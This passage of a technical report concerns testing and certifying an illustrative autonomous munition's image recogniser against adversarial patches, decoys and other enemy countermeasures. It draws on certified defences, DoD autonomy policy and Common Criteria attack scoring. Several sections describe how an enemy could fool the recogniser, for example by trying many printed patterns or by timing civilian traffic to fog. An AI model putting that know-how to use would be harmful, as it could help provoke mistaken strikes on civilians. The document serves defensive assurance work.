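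1. It classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. One of the masks hid the patch, so the patch had no influence on at least one of the votes.
2. If the labels disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. If a minority label survives all of these second masks, the defence returns it.
3. If no minority label survives, the defence returns the majority label.

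To certify a clean image, testers apply every pair of masks to it. If the classifier labels the image correctly under every pair, no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's result. Once the first mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the right label whatever second mask is added. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong label, but that label changes when a second mask hides the patch. No wrong label can therefore hold under every second mask, so the defence returns the right one.

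This proof needs no assumption about how the classifier works and, unlike smoothing, has no statistical error, but it does require a classifier that stays accurate when part of the picture is missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With two ordinary classifiers, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures, because they often misread a sign with a piece missing. After the researchers trained the classifiers on masked pictures, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures with the defence running fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each certificate took 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 masks and 630 pairs of masks.

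### Published levels of certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise certificates as certified accuracy. *MRCert* (2026) defines this as the share of images that have both a correct predicted label and a certificate, since a wrong prediction can also be stable. The table lists the 2026 traffic-sign result alongside older ImageNet results.

| Source | Classifier and test pictures | Bound on the attacker | Certified accuracy |
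|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Smoothed ResNet-50, 500 ImageNet pictures | ‖δ‖ below 0.5 | 49% |
| The same | The same | ‖δ‖ below 1.0 | 37% |
| The same | The same | ‖δ‖ below 3.0 | 12% |
| PatchCleanser, 2022, from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* | ImageNet | Square patch, 2% of pixels, anywhere | 62.1% |
| *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, 2026 | ResNet-50, 2,000 GTSRB pictures | Patch of 2.4% | 60.0% |

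The last two rows can't be ranked because they use different images and patch sizes. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, so more than a quarter of the images it classified correctly had no certificate. Newer work uses similar bounds. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence, also allows the patch any content and any position, and its ImageNet tests cover patches of 1%, 2% and 3%.

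Some defences have certified accuracy much closer to their clean accuracy because they offer a weaker guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy 0.5% to 5.8% below clean accuracy on three datasets. This kind of certificate guarantees that the system will raise a warning when a patch succeeds, but the system then has no label to act on.

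### What certificates offer an accrediting official

The main argument for certificates is that they don't depend on the skill of the red team. Later attackers have broken many defences that had survived their inventors' own tests, but a valid certificate holds against every attack within the stated set, including future ones. Testers therefore don't need to estimate the enemy's mathematical talent or computing power. Certification also requires them to define the set of attacks precisely, which gives officials something definite to dispute. If an intelligence officer thinks the enemy will use patches twice as large, the testers can rerun the certification at that size.

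Certified accuracy, however, is estimated from a sample and has the same weaknesses as any other sample statistic. The munition's 620 certificates out of 1,000 support a true share above about 59% at 95% confidence, provided that the images are a random sample from the operational profile. If they aren't, the figure can be badly wrong. Suppose the method certifies 64% of vehicles in open country but only 24% in towns, where the background is more cluttered. With 5% of encounters in towns, the average is 62%. If the fighting moves and 60% of encounters are in towns, the average falls to 40%. A wrong profile therefore weakens both the statistical and the adversarial evidence in the assurance case.

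Certified accuracy takes the worst case over patches but an average over scenes, so it does not measure what an enemy could achieve by choosing the scene as well as the patch. An enemy who knows which views lack a certificate can park the lorry to present one of those views and place the patch there. Against that enemy, 62% certified accuracy does not guarantee surviving 62% of attacks, and one uncertified view with a working patch may be enough for an attack to succeed. The average still has some meaning because the time of day and the other traffic remain partly outside the enemy's control, but an official should not read it as the probability of surviving an attack.

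The figure also overstates protection over a whole encounter with one vehicle. An encounter is safe from patches throughout only if every frame on which the munition could act has a certificate. The share of encounters that meet this condition can't exceed the share of certified frames and will usually be smaller.

Certificates from smoothing add their own error. Cohen and colleagues allow each picture a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate. Over 1,000 pictures, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%. Testers can reduce that limit to 5% by allowing 0.005% per picture, which lowers the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 only slightly, from about 1.91 to 1.86.

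Proofs about networks also depend on verification software, which has bugs. The organisers of the verification contest do not know the right answers in advance, and one of their benchmarks is designed to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Testers can check for such errors by attacking the certified pictures. If an attack succeeds within the bound, either the verifier is wrong or the testers used it incorrectly.

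Testers calculate a masking defence's certificate from a clean picture, but in the field the munition receives a picture that may already contain a patch, so it cannot check whether the clean version would have been certified. *MRCert* therefore also measures a stricter quantity, the share of pictures for which every patched version still gets the right label and a certificate of its own. A munition meant to strike only on certified pictures would need this stricter property.

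### Pictures without a certificate

The munition's 380 images without a certificate may or may not be robust, and a search for working patches can show that some are not. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On the same images, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy, because no attack succeeds where a proof holds. The true share of robust images lies between the two figures.

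Suppose the munition's testers attack the 380 undecided images and find working patches for 140. The proof form of the claim still covers 620 images, and the search form now covers the other 240, but only for the level of effort the testers spent. The true share of robust images is therefore between 62% and 86%. A weak attack would leave this range misleadingly wide. In the traffic-sign tests, the better classifier labelled 85.7% of images correctly under an actual patch, compared with the 60.0% that had certificates. However, the researchers had designed that patch to fool the undefended classifier, and one aimed at the defence itself might have done more damage.

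### Where the provable set and the physical attack differ

The most serious objection to certificates is that they cover sets of attacks chosen because mathematicians can prove things about them, and an enemy has no reason to stay inside those sets. Bastian criticises most earlier academic work for ignoring physically feasible attacks and the rest of the system around the model. The National Academies similarly found benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks. Small total changes to an image's colour values are convenient to certify with smoothing, but few attackers in the field could control every pixel to within a grey level, and an attacker who can use paint does not need that precision.

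The patch bound is closer to something an enemy could do. It is stricter than necessary in one respect, because the proof covers any colour value in every pixel of the patch, while a real print loses colour and fades in the sun. The bound does not cover two patches at once, netting over the whole vehicle, or a bright lamp pointed at the camera.

A limit in pixels does not correspond to a fixed limit in metres, even for a single printed panel. Suppose the munition's camera has a field of view 30 degrees wide and looks straight down at a lorry with a panel 3 metres square on its roof. The panel stays within the 2% bound until the munition is about 46 metres away. At half that distance it covers 8% of the image, so the certificates no longer apply in the last part of the dive. Beyond about 180 metres, the bound is too loose, because it allows a patch large enough to cover a lorry 12 metres long.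 An attacker could then replace the lorry with a picture of a tank. No classifier could tell the difference from that image alone, so no sound method could certify it. Some of the 380 undecided images may be of this kind, and for them the testers should restate the bound in metres before they look for a better proof.

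## Where natural variation ends and deliberate attack begins

The munition's assurance case assumes that every condition falls under one of its two claims. Rain belongs to the reliability claim and a printed patch to the bounded-adversary claim, but much of what a camera records over a battlefield is harder to classify. The recogniser might go untested in smoke screens if the team running the random trials leaves them out because the enemy lays them, and the team working on certificates leaves them out because smoke is not a patch.

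The testers need a rule for assigning each condition to either the statistical or the adversarial leg of the argument. The three candidate rules below, like the munition, are illustrative and do not come from a published standard.

### Three possible rules

Under the intent rule, a condition belongs to the adversary leg if somebody created it to deceive. This is close to how people usually distinguish an attack from an accident, but it leaves open who the deception must be aimed at. An army may hang camouflage nets to hide from people without knowing about the recogniser. The broad reading used here includes conditions created to deceive any observer, human or machine.

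Under the distribution rule, a condition belongs to the adversary leg if it is rare or absent in the operational profile. Testers can apply this rule without guessing at motives. They first have to group images into kinds, because any individual image is rare, and then set a threshold for rarity, such as one encounter in 1,000.

The responsiveness rule sorts conditions by whether they would change if the classifier changed. If the munition's makers swapped its classifier for one with different weaknesses, the rain would not change, but an enemy who knew of the swap would print a different patch. Rain therefore belongs to the reliability leg and the patch to the adversary leg.

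The responsiveness rule has a basis in the error-rate formula, p = Σ Op(x) · I(x), where Op(x) is the frequency of input x, and I(x) is 1 if the recogniser gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Random trials can predict p in the field only if Op does not depend on which inputs the recogniser gets wrong. An enemy who steers encounters towards those inputs makes Op depend on I.

### Seven hard cases

Some cases in the table involve tanks misidentified as something else. The munition's figures leave out this error, but the buyer needs a rule for it as well as for the error they cover. The distribution column assumes that the testers built the profile from weather archives, peacetime traffic footage and their own army's exercises, where nets and smoke screens are common.

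| Condition | Intent | Distribution | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on a hull | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability, until crews learn that it works |
| Ordinary camouflage nets | Adversary | Reliability | Reliability, until the enemy adapts them |
| Smoke from fires | Reliability | Adversary | Reliability |
| Smoke laid as a screen | Adversary | Reliability | Adversary |
| Decoys older than the classifier | Adversary | Adversary | Reliability for their design, adversary for their use |
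| Jamming aimed at someone else | Unclear | Adversary | Reliability |
| Civilians' changes to their own vehicles | Reliability | Adversary | Reliability, until drivers learn what the munition strikes |

Smoke from a screen and smoke from a burning fuel depot can look identical to a camera. The intent rule still separates them, which makes some sense because a crew lays a screen when it hears the munition coming, while a depot burns regardless. The distribution rule classifies them the other way round, assigning the burning depot to the adversary leg. The only claim in that leg is about patches covering 2% of the image, which has no bearing on an image full of smoke.

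The intent rule removes camouflage nets from the random sample, even though they are an everyday condition. The testers would then estimate how well the recogniser finds tanks using only pictures of tanks without nets, and few commanders would find that estimate useful. The responsiveness rule keeps standard nets in the sample because an army would hang them whichever recogniser the munition carried. It moves nets out of the sample only when the enemy starts cutting or colouring them to defeat this particular recogniser.

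An inflatable tank made thirty years ago cannot have been designed in response to the recogniser. But the enemy decides each day where to put it, and will presumably put out more decoys if munitions keep diving on them. The rule therefore has to cover an object's use as well as its design.

If the enemy jams satellite navigation to throw other drones off course, the munition may drift too, and its camera then sees vehicles from angles the testers seldom sampled. The intent rule gives no clear answer, because the jamming is hostile but not aimed at the munition. Under the responsiveness rule, the testers can treat this jamming like bad weather and add it to the profile, if they can find out how common it is.

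The last case matters most for the munition's own claims. Suppose civilian drivers weld steel plates to their vans as protection against shell splinters, and the plates make the vans look armoured. The drivers don't intend to deceive anyone, so the vans belong in the reliability leg under the intent rule, but random trials will miss them if the profile contains only peacetime traffic. The vans belong in the adversary leg under the distribution rule, but plates over a whole van are far outside the patch bound, so that leg provides no evidence about them either.

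If the drivers later learn what the munition strikes, they may change their vans again to look less like targets. This change would be a response to the classifier, but it would lower the error rate. Treating it as an attack would waste some testing without making anyone less safe.

### What each rule costs

The intent rule requires testers to judge intent, which they cannot see. Mud on a tank looks the same whether the tank drove through a wet field or the crew smeared it on. A supplier who wants to protect a reliability figure can blame a mistaken strike on deception, and the buyer will struggle to prove otherwise.

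The distribution rule is easier to apply but also easier to abuse. The people who write the profile also decide which conditions count as attacks, so they can move an awkward condition to the other leg of the argument by changing one percentage. Under this rule, an attack also counts as natural variation once it becomes common. If the enemy paints stripes on half its lorries, the stripes enter the profile, and random trials then measure the error rate against the old pattern while the enemy works on a new one.

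The responsiveness rule requires predicting what an enemy would do if the weapon were different. That depends on what the enemy knows, which intelligence analysts have to assess, and the answer can change within weeks. Applied strictly, the rule could also leave nothing for the reliability leg to cover, because an army probably adjusts its routes and travel times a little in response to every weapon it faces.

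Responsiveness is still the best of the three criteria because it protects the premise the reliability arithmetic depends on. A workable version would assign a condition solely to the reliability leg only if the testers can explain why someone who knew the recogniser's errors would not, or could not, change how often the recogniser meets that condition. Terrain and season may pass this test if the munition's own side chooses the place and time of the campaign, but nets, decoys and smoke screens would not.

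### An attacker who alters nothing

Even weather may not count as purely natural variation, because an enemy can choose when to act. Suppose dawn fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the recogniser mistakes 4% of civilian vehicles for armoured targets in fog but only 0.01% otherwise. The average error rate is about 0.05%, half the buyer's limit. The enemy then notices the pattern, lets civilian traffic through a checkpoint only in dawn fog, and shows a tank nearby to draw a munition. Without altering any vehicle, the enemy has raised the error rate to 4%, eighty times the average.

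Such an enemy would have a motive beyond wasting a munition. In a letter to the Pentagon about updating its autonomy directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could cause US forces to lose access, bases or overflight rights abroad. He thought this raised the risk that adversaries would manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents.

Under all three rules, fog belongs in the reliability leg if the testers consider only the fog. Nobody made it to deceive, it is common enough to be in the profile, and it would form whichever recogniser the munition carried. The responsiveness rule works better if the testers consider the whole encounter of munition, lorry and fog. The enemy would have picked different weather for a recogniser with a different weakness, so the encounter responds to the recogniser even though the fog does not. Considering the whole encounter does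 not fix the distribution rule, because each foggy encounter looks ordinary on its own.

The patch certificates don't help much either. An attacker who adds nothing is within the 2% bound, so an image that the recogniser gets wrong without a patch can never have a certificate. The bounded-adversary claim therefore doesn't cover exactly the images that this enemy wants.

A more active enemy reproduces natural errors instead of waiting for them. An analyst who watches footage of past strikes might notice that the munition hit a lorry carrying a long pipe over its cab, and have pipes loaded onto other lorries. This requires neither a copy of the recogniser nor any mathematics. It counts as an attack under all three rules as long as such loads are rare, but that agreement is of little use because evidence about square patches doesn't cover a load of pipes.

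The testers can limit the damage by making the reliability claim about the worst kind of scene instead of the average. With 20 kinds of scene, they would need 2,995 trials of each without a failure, or 59,900 in all, to claim at 95% confidence that every kind has an error rate below 0.1%. An enemy who can only choose among those kinds then cannot push the rate above that limit. But a recogniser with an error rate of 0.01% in every kind, a tenth of what the buyer permits, would pass only about once in 400 attempts. The claim also doesn't cover an enemy who chooses particular scenes within a kind, as the analyst with the pipes does.

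### The Marines and the cardboard box

In the best-known military story about fooling a detector, Marines used no printed patterns or calculation. Paul Scharre tells it in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with his comments. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot carrying the sensor and touch it without being detected.

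All eight succeeded, according to Phil Root, then deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

The three rules give the same result in this case. The Marines meant to deceive, the training data showed people walking, not somersaulting, and the Marines would presumably have tried something else if the detector had recognised somersaults. If the developers had added somersaults to the data, somersaults would have belonged to the reliability leg under the distribution rule, and the next squad would have needed another way to evade detection. A test the day before on a random sample of walking Marines could have shown an excellent detection rate.

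The story is often repeated, but the evidence for it is thin. Root told it to Scharre, and journalists took it from Scharre's book. Task & Purpose doesn't date the exercise, describe the model, give a detection rate for people walking normally or cite a DARPA report. Some details also differ between accounts. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) describes the US Army testing a monitoring system.

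Scharre said that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even worse guide to current systems. Root also thought people were harder to recognise than vehicles, because a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, so the result may not apply to the munition. The result needs less documentation if it is used as an existence proof. If Root's account is right, a single Marine in a box was enough to refute any claim that nobody on foot could get past that detector.

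### How Directive 3000.09 defines failure

US policy uses one definition of failure for all causes. The glossary of the Department of Defense's autonomy directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended. The possible causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The first version of the directive, in 2012, already listed enemy cyberattacks alongside human error and malfunctions, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

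The National Academies' term "AI corruption" similarly covers both deliberate causes, such as a break-in at a server, and unintentional ones, such as heavy rain or fog that distorts what a sensor picks up.

A supplier who shows that the munition errs on fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles in natural conditions has therefore not shown its probability of failure as the directive defines failure, which includes errors caused by decoys and spoofing. A mistaken strike still counts as a failure even if the supplier proves that the enemy provoked it. The welded vans count too, as an unanticipated situation, whichever leg the testers assigned them to.

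The directive leaves room for a two-part argument, because its definition settles what officials have to minimise but not how testers collect the evidence. Elsewhere the directive separates the two concerns, for example in its instruction that the military services make AI resilient in real-world settings "and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". However, the definition rules out a division so strict that an incident can fall outside both parts because of how it came about.

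The directive also implies that the boundary has to move. It calls for confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is close to the idea of responsiveness. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ too much for the old approval to cover them.

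All of this is based on the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3, 2026. If an update removed enemy countermeasures from the definition, suppliers would have an argument for excluding errors provoked by an enemy from their figures.

### Testing ambiguous conditions under both legs

Testers can avoid having to classify a doubtful condition as either natural variation or attack by testing it both ways. For smoke, the random trials would include fires and smoke screens as often as the testers expect the system to encounter them. Separately, a red team would choose the thickness, timing and position of the smoke to make a lorry look as much like a tank as possible.

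The two kinds of test overlap a little. The National Academies expect ordinary performance tests to reveal attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, but not hidden faults that appear only when triggered. So the random trials may catch a crude use of smoke, while the red team's job is to find more sophisticated uses.

Double testing has drawbacks. The masking proof covers patches but not smoke or nets, so for most ambiguous conditions the evidence in the adversary leg comes only from a search. Conditions can also occur together, and the seven in the table form 21 pairs even without changes in lighting. An official who adds the risks from the two legs may count the same failure twice, which overstates the danger but errs on the side of caution.

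The repair also fails if the supplier can choose which result to use. If the red team defeats the recogniser by laying smoke in a particular way, the supplier may argue that smoke is a natural condition and point to the clean random trials. The buyer should therefore list the ambiguous conditions before testing starts and require the recogniser to pass both the statistical and the adversarial tests for each one. The list would still omit the welded vans if nobody had thought of them.

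## Intelligence threat assessments as the source of the adversary bound

So far, the 2% limit on patch size has been the testers' choice. A buyer will want a better reason for it, because certificates at that limit are very useful against an enemy who prints small patches but of little use against one who prints large ones. Intelligence analysts already give US weapon programmes an official description of the enemy, which is the obvious place to look for a limit.

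### How a programme obtains its official threat

The Validated On-line Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report is the central document and the authoritative assessment of the threats to a particular weapon. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which is optional guidance, explains how analysts produce one. A Threat Steering Group first brings together the programme office, the testers, the programme's intelligence analyst and someone from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or a military service's intelligence centre. The group reviews the weapon's main performance requirements and critical components to identify the relevant threats. An intelligence production centre then writes the report, and the DIA validates it if the programme is in one of the top categories.

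The department requires a VOLT report for major acquisitions and for programmes that the director of operational testing oversees. A cheap munition bought by a faster route may never get one. The programme's analyst can instead write a tailored assessment from existing intelligence and open sources, but nobody validates that assessment. According to the guidebook, this is often better than nothing. The result then depends heavily on the analyst, and GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the department had no certification for some of the people who do this work. Later rules make the services responsible for managing the award of credentials.

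Programmes also set critical intelligence parameters, which are thresholds of foreign capability beyond which the weapon may no longer perform its mission. One example is the range at which an enemy radar can detect an aircraft. Intelligence centres watch for developments that approach these thresholds. If an enemy passes one, the parameter is "breached", and the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires the programme manager to convene the Configuration Steering Board, a panel that reviews changes to the programme, to decide on a response. The services are supposed to anticipate a breach and fund an upgrade before it happens.

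The same instruction directs planners to consider the threat at least ten years after the weapon first becomes operational. It also requires that the threats testers imitate in operational tests be validated and accredited. A test team that prints its own copy of an enemy pattern would therefore need confirmation that the copy is accurate.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 left in place

These procedures developed alongside the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Joint Staff reviewed requirements for new weapons. In August 2025, the Department of Defense memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered the Joint Staff to start dismantling JCIDS immediately and to rescind its manuals within 120 days. Each military service became responsible for its own requirements. According to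 the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the JCIDS policy on January 15, 2026.

Threat reports and critical intelligence parameters are probably still in use. The log lists no change to the acquisition intelligence instruction between November 2024 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the log also omits a testing manual from February 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) implements the instruction, and the Space Force has its own certification that critical intelligence parameters, which it calls "capability" intelligence parameters, support its programmes.

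The review process above the programme manager after a breach is less clear. The 2020 instruction assigns the review to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs under a JCIDS charter, but the memorandum ordered that charter rescinded. The programme manager's duty to convene the board does not depend on the charter.

Testing rules also rely on intelligence. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires testers to use the latest intelligence and to plan how they will re-evaluate a weapon in service as threats change. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) bases the attacks in cyber tests on current threat intelligence and earlier results.

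### From a threat statement to a patch size

Suppose the munition's threat report states that the enemy uses printed decoy patterns. That statement is not specific enough to test a recogniser against. It leaves open even the attacker's goal, since the enemy might put a pattern on a plywood frame to waste a munition, on a civilian lorry to draw a strike that could kill the driver, or on a tank to hide it. The munition's bounded-adversary claim covers only the lorry case.

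Even if the analysts confirm that the patterns are on lorries, the testers need four more items. The values below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part of the bound | What intelligence could supply | What the engineer must add | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | Photographs of sheets 2 metres square, one per roof | A margin for larger sheets | One sheet, 3 metres square |
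| Viewing range | Where on the vehicle the sheet lies | The distances at which the munition acts on a label | 300 to 60 metres |
| Knowledge of the model | Reports that the enemy has recovered unexploded munitions | An assumption where there are no reports | All parameters |
| Number of attempts | How many different patterns have appeared in the field | The enemy's unseen attempts on a computer | Unlimited |

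The margin on size has some basis in policy. The Department of Defense requires programmes seeking bids to turn the threat into engineering specifications that exceed it, but the instruction gives no figure for the margin, so the three metres is the engineer's judgement.

The viewing range determines how many pixels a metre spans. With the 30-degree camera from the earlier example, looking straight down from 60 metres, one metre on the roof spans about 20 pixels. The 3-metre sheet is then 60 pixels on a side and fills 1.2% of the image. The existing certificates cover squares 78 pixels on a side, or 3.9 metres at that distance, so they cover this sheet. At 300 metres the sheet is only 12 pixels on a side, and the testers could prove a much easier claim than the one they attempted.

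The number of sheets also matters, because the certificates cover only one patch. If the enemy lays a 2-metre sheet at each end of a 12-metre lorry, no single certified square contains both, although together they fill only 1% of the image.

The number of attempts an enemy can make is the hardest part to estimate. Analysts might count the patterns that appear on roads, but they would miss the thousands of designs that an enemy with a copy of the recogniser can reject before printing one. Even an enemy without a copy can test a pattern whenever a munition flies over. Suppose 40 munitions fly over each week, each meets a new pattern, and each pattern has a 1 in 500 chance of working. The enemy has a 15% chance of finding a working pattern within two weeks and a 98% chance within a year. A red team that stopped after 80 patterns would have tested only as many as the enemy tries in the first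 two weeks. An enemy who learned from failures would do better than these figures suggest.

The testers need to know only the size, number and position of the sheets for a proof, and analysts have some chance of observing these. A claim based on search also depends on the enemy's knowledge and effort, and intelligence will usually provide much less information about those.

### Who decides what is practicable

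The Department of Defense's autonomy directive sets a different standard for the bound, the "realistic and practicable countermeasures" of adaptive adversaries. Its 2023 glossary defines neither adjective. In ordinary English, a countermeasure is practicable if the enemy could carry it out, even if no one has seen it done. An enemy who prints 2-metre sheets can presumably join two of them. If so, a bound limited to the sheets in the photographs is narrower than the directive requires.

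The directive's wording is also inconsistent. Its section on testing mentions adaptive adversaries but omits the limit to practicable countermeasures, and its criteria for senior review refer to "possible adversary actions", which could include almost anything. A supplier who wants a narrow bound can cite the passage that contains the limit, and a sceptical tester can cite the other two.

Nobody is specifically responsible for deciding what is practicable. Intelligence bodies describe what the enemy has. The director of operational testing approves the test plans for weapons under the office's oversight, and so strongly influences which countermeasures the testers try. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check the test plans before formal development. Before fielding, the vice chairman and two under secretaries check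 that the tests covered possible enemy action.

The first review is the better time to settle the bound because the supplier can still design for it. Officials who first see the 3-metre figure after testing can only accept it, restrict the weapon's use or send the programme back. A written bound would also help later reviewers judge whether the expected countermeasures had changed enough to require a new approval.

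### Objections to relying on intelligence

The Department of Defense defines a threat as an adversary's intention and capability, and capability is much easier to observe. Capability rules out many possible missile threats because few countries can build a good missile, but almost any army can print an adversarial pattern on a sheet. A bound that covers everything the enemy could print will therefore be very wide, while one that covers only what analysts think the enemy intends will rest on their weakest evidence. Testers can base the bound on capability and use judgements about intent to choose which attacks the red team tries first. If those judgements are wrong, the red team loses some time, but the claim still covers the same attacks.

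Attacks on models also give little warning. A new missile needs test flights, which foreign sensors may detect years before it enters service, but an enemy can design a pattern on a laptop and print it the night before using it. Critical parameters are less well suited to such attacks because they work best when a capability grows slowly towards a threshold. Analysts might still notice soldiers collecting unexploded munitions or strange sheets on a training ground. The programme can also avoid depending on some warnings. For example, the patch claim already assumes that the enemy has the model, so news that the enemy has obtained it would not weaken the claim.

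Threat assessments become less reliable over time, and a forecast of adversarial pattern designs ten years after the weapon's first operational use is hardly credible. The patterns' size is easier to forecast, since lorries will probably still be about as big as they are now. To deal with surprises, the Department of Defense's directive requires a monitoring regime and, before fielding, a demonstration that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Reprogramming helps only once someone has noticed the new pattern, and the retrained recogniser then needs new trials and certificates.

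Secrecy can keep developers from learning the bound they have to build to, because the Department of Defense keeps its threat reports on classified networks that some developers can't access. The programme office can give them an engineering limit without the intelligence behind it. For example, a limit of "one sheet of any design, 3 metres square" does not reveal that the enemy's sheets measure 2 metres or who photographed them. But developers who see only the limit can't point out that the analysts missed something, such as a second sheet. Some secrecy is still useful, for the same reason that testers withhold their test pictures.

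Intelligence about current practice is also a poor guide to how an enemy will respond to the munition. Until the munition enters service, nobody has much reason to design patterns against it, so the sheets in the photographs are a response to older weapons or to human pilots. A red team with a copy of the recogniser can try to anticipate the enemy's response, but its results are still the testers' forecast. This objection is largely correct. One photograph of a larger sheet in a threat report is enough to show that a bound is too small, but no such report can show that a bound is large enough for an enemy who has not yet reacted.

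### Limits from physics and cost

The testers could instead base the limit on what would fit on the lorry. If its roof is 2.5 metres wide and 12 metres long, no flat sheet on it can be larger than that, whatever the enemy intends. The table compares the possible limits when the munition is 60 metres away.

| Basis for the limit | Largest pattern | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets in the photographs | 2 × 2 metres | 0.5% |
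| Photographs plus the engineer's margin | 3 × 3 metres | 1.2% |
| Existing certificates | 3.9 × 3.9 metres | 2.0% |
| Size of the roof | 2.5 × 12 metres | 3.9% |

The roof limit stays valid as long as the lorries do not change. It needs no secret sources, and the developer can check it with a tape measure. However, the munition cannot be certified against it without another sensor or viewing angle, because a sheet over the whole roof can show the camera a picture of a tank. Even the roof limit does not cover patterns on the road beside the lorry.

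A limit based on cost, which would exclude attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, works poorly for printed sheets. If sheeting costs \$10 a square metre and the munition costs \$50,000, covering the whole roof costs \$300, or 0.6% of the price of the munition it might waste. Cost would be a better guide to elaborate attacks, such as building a heated, full-size replica of a tank, but setting the limit would still require guessing how much the enemy is willing to pay. An enemy who wants an American munition to kill civilians may value that far above the munition's price.

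For this munition, the programme could reasonably start from the roof limit and record why the certified claim covers less. It can then set a critical parameter at the edge of what the certificates cover, so that any sheet more than 3.9 metres long, or any second sheet on the same vehicle, would breach it. If a photograph showed a fully covered roof, the steering board would meet. Until its decision reached the units in the field, they would still be launching munitions whose certificates did not cover the patterns in use.

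## Ratings of attacker effort in Common Criteria and biometric certification

A limit on patch size restricts what an enemy can put in front of the camera, but not how long the enemy works on the pattern or how skilled its designers are. A claim based on search needs limits on both, and intelligence reports seldom supply them. Security certifiers have the same problem with smartcards and network equipment. They use an international standard called Common Criteria to score the effort behind each attack in points, and call this score its "attack potential".

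The scoring rules are in CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a manual from the standard's maintenance board. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists this edition as the current release and its errata as mandatory. Version 1.2 of the errata, CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)*, dates from October 2025. ISO (2026) has since published its own new edition of the methodology, ISO/IEC 18045:2026, but the points below come from the 2022 manual.

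### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; for limits of two to six months, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 in turn; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
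| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the working attack. Expertise is general skill, such as knowing how neural networks behave, while knowledge of the product means facts about the product's design. Developers share "restricted" facts under non-disclosure agreements, and only a few people know "critical" ones. The window of opportunity is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product. It is rated moderate if the attack needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult beyond that.

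One factor can often substitute for another. An expert who needs a week scores 7 for time and expertise combined, and a proficient attacker who needs two months scores 10, though both may end up with the same attack.

A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more "beyond High". The developer chooses one of five vulnerability-analysis levels, which determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for vulnerabilities and which attackers the product must resist.

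| Level | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score a successful attack may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | Search of public information | Basic | 10 |
| VAN.2 | The same, plus an unstructured analysis | Basic | 10 |
| VAN.3 | Focused analysis of parts that cause concern | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| VAN.4 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate | 20 |
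| VAN.5 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | High | 25 |

The evaluators list possible attacks, score each one on paper and test those they are unsure about. The product fails if any attack that scores below the threshold works. For example, a product that claims VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points works. A pass means that the evaluators found no such attack, so it is the search form of the adversary claim. Attacks that take more effort may remain, and CCMB calls the weaknesses behind them residual vulnerabilities. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) does not require evaluators to test whether anyone could exploit weaknesses beyond the assumed level.

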